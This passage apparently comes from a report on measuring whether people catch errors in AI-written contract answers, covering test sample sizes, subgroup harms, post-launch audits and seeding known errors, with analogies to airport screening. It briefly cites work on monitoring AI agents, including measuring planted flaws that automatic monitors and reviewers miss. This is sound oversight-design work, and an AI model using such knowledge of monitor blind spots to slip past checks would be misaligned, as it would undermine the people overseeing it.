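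Even if a result is statistically significant, the true fall may be too small to justify the change. If the test with 143 people per group finds a fall of ten points, the true fall could plausibly be from 3 to 17 points. In this example, the passage is worth adding only if the fall is nearly five points or more. Even if the company knew the other quantities exactly, it would need about 250 people per group to be reasonably sure the fall is that large.

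The estimate for right answers needs just as much care, because there are so many of them. If each person also judges 16 right answers, and users of the old design reject 10% of them, the test can measure a change in that share only to within about 3.5 points. If a rise of 3.5 points went unnoticed, users would reject about 33 more right answers per 1,000 answers, while the passage prevents only five errors.

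The company should apply the same rule to each group of users, because a good average can hide a loss. In this invented result, the average is exactly the fall the company hoped for:

| Users | Share of users | Wrong answers accepted with link | Wrong answers accepted with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read contracts in their first language | 80% | 40% | 26% |
| Read contracts in a second language | 20% | 40% | 46% |
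| Everyone | 100% | 40% | 30% |

Second-language readers might do worse if they used to open the contract in a translation program and can't do that with a passage shown on the screen. If they do, the company should reject this version of the design or keep the link for those users until it fixes the problem. An average can hide this kind of harm, and it can also hide a benefit concentrated in one group, as in the economics course where the weakest students gained most.

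With only 143 people per group, about 29 would be second-language readers, and their apparent loss of six points could be due to chance. The company shouldn't launch just because the loss is uncertain. It could decide in advance that no group of readers may accept over five points more wrong answers than before, then recruit enough people to rule that out. If second-language readers really gain ten points, about 50 of them in each test group would usually be enough. If the passage makes no difference to them, the test would need about 475 in each, so showing that a design does no harm can take far more people than showing that it helps.

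### Measuring after launch

A test result can go out of date when the provider changes the model, users get used to the design or the questions change. The company should repeat the seeded test after a major model update, using errors taken from the new model. Between tests, it can audit a random sample of finished answers, drawn separately for each group of users. The auditors shouldn't know which design the user had or whether the user checked the answer. If an audit of 400 answers finds eight uncaught errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.9%, so an audit of that size could detect a large drop in checking but not a small one.

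Corrections provide further evidence if the company traces them. When a supplier disputes a notice period, someone should find the original answer, establish who accepted it and look for other answers with the same fault. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project that did this with software faults. After confirming a fault, the developer had an AI agent fix it, search for similar ones and record the lesson. The developer said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," so the project also recreated known failures to check that its tests caught them.

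The number of corrections alone is hard to interpret, because it rises both when the tool makes more mistakes and when people catch more of them. The delay before a correction is more informative. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about overseeing AI agents, proposes splitting this delay into the time until a monitor flags the problem, the time until a person reviews the flag and the time until someone fixes the problem. It also proposes measuring the share of deliberately planted flaws that both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers miss.

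Airport security already uses seeded errors in live work. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that screeners who spot a false weapon learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard need more training. GAO (2016), the US Congress's audit office, recommended that airports submit complete results and that the Transportation Security Administration analyse them nationally. A company that seeds errors should also look for missing results, because the teams that don't report may be the busiest.

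Seeding known errors may also help people detect real ones. In four experiments by Becker and colleagues, people found more rare targets when the researchers added images with known targets. But the benefit depended on how closely the added targets resembled the real ones, so planting wrong dates may not help staff notice missing clauses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people screen each case.

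Seeded errors are safest in a copy of the workflow that uses invented documents. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) used this approach for financial audits because experiments on client documents weren't permitted. It listed each planted error and confirmed that the document sets meant to be clean contained none.

Seeding errors in live work is reasonable only if every answer has to pass an approval step. The software should block copying and sending until the user accepts or rejects the answer, then immediately reveal any seeded error and replace it with the correct version. Someone other than the user should keep a list of every seeded error and confirm each day that none remains in a file, an email or the documents the AI searches. Staff should know that the company seeds errors, but not which answers it has altered. An ordinary chatbot is unsuitable because a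 person can read a wrong dose and act on it without first accepting or rejecting the answer.

Revealing each seeded error gives users feedback, which can change how they check. Epping and colleagues therefore recommend separating the items used to train people from those used to measure them. The contract company could use seeded errors to keep its staff alert and the random audits to find out how many real errors still get through.
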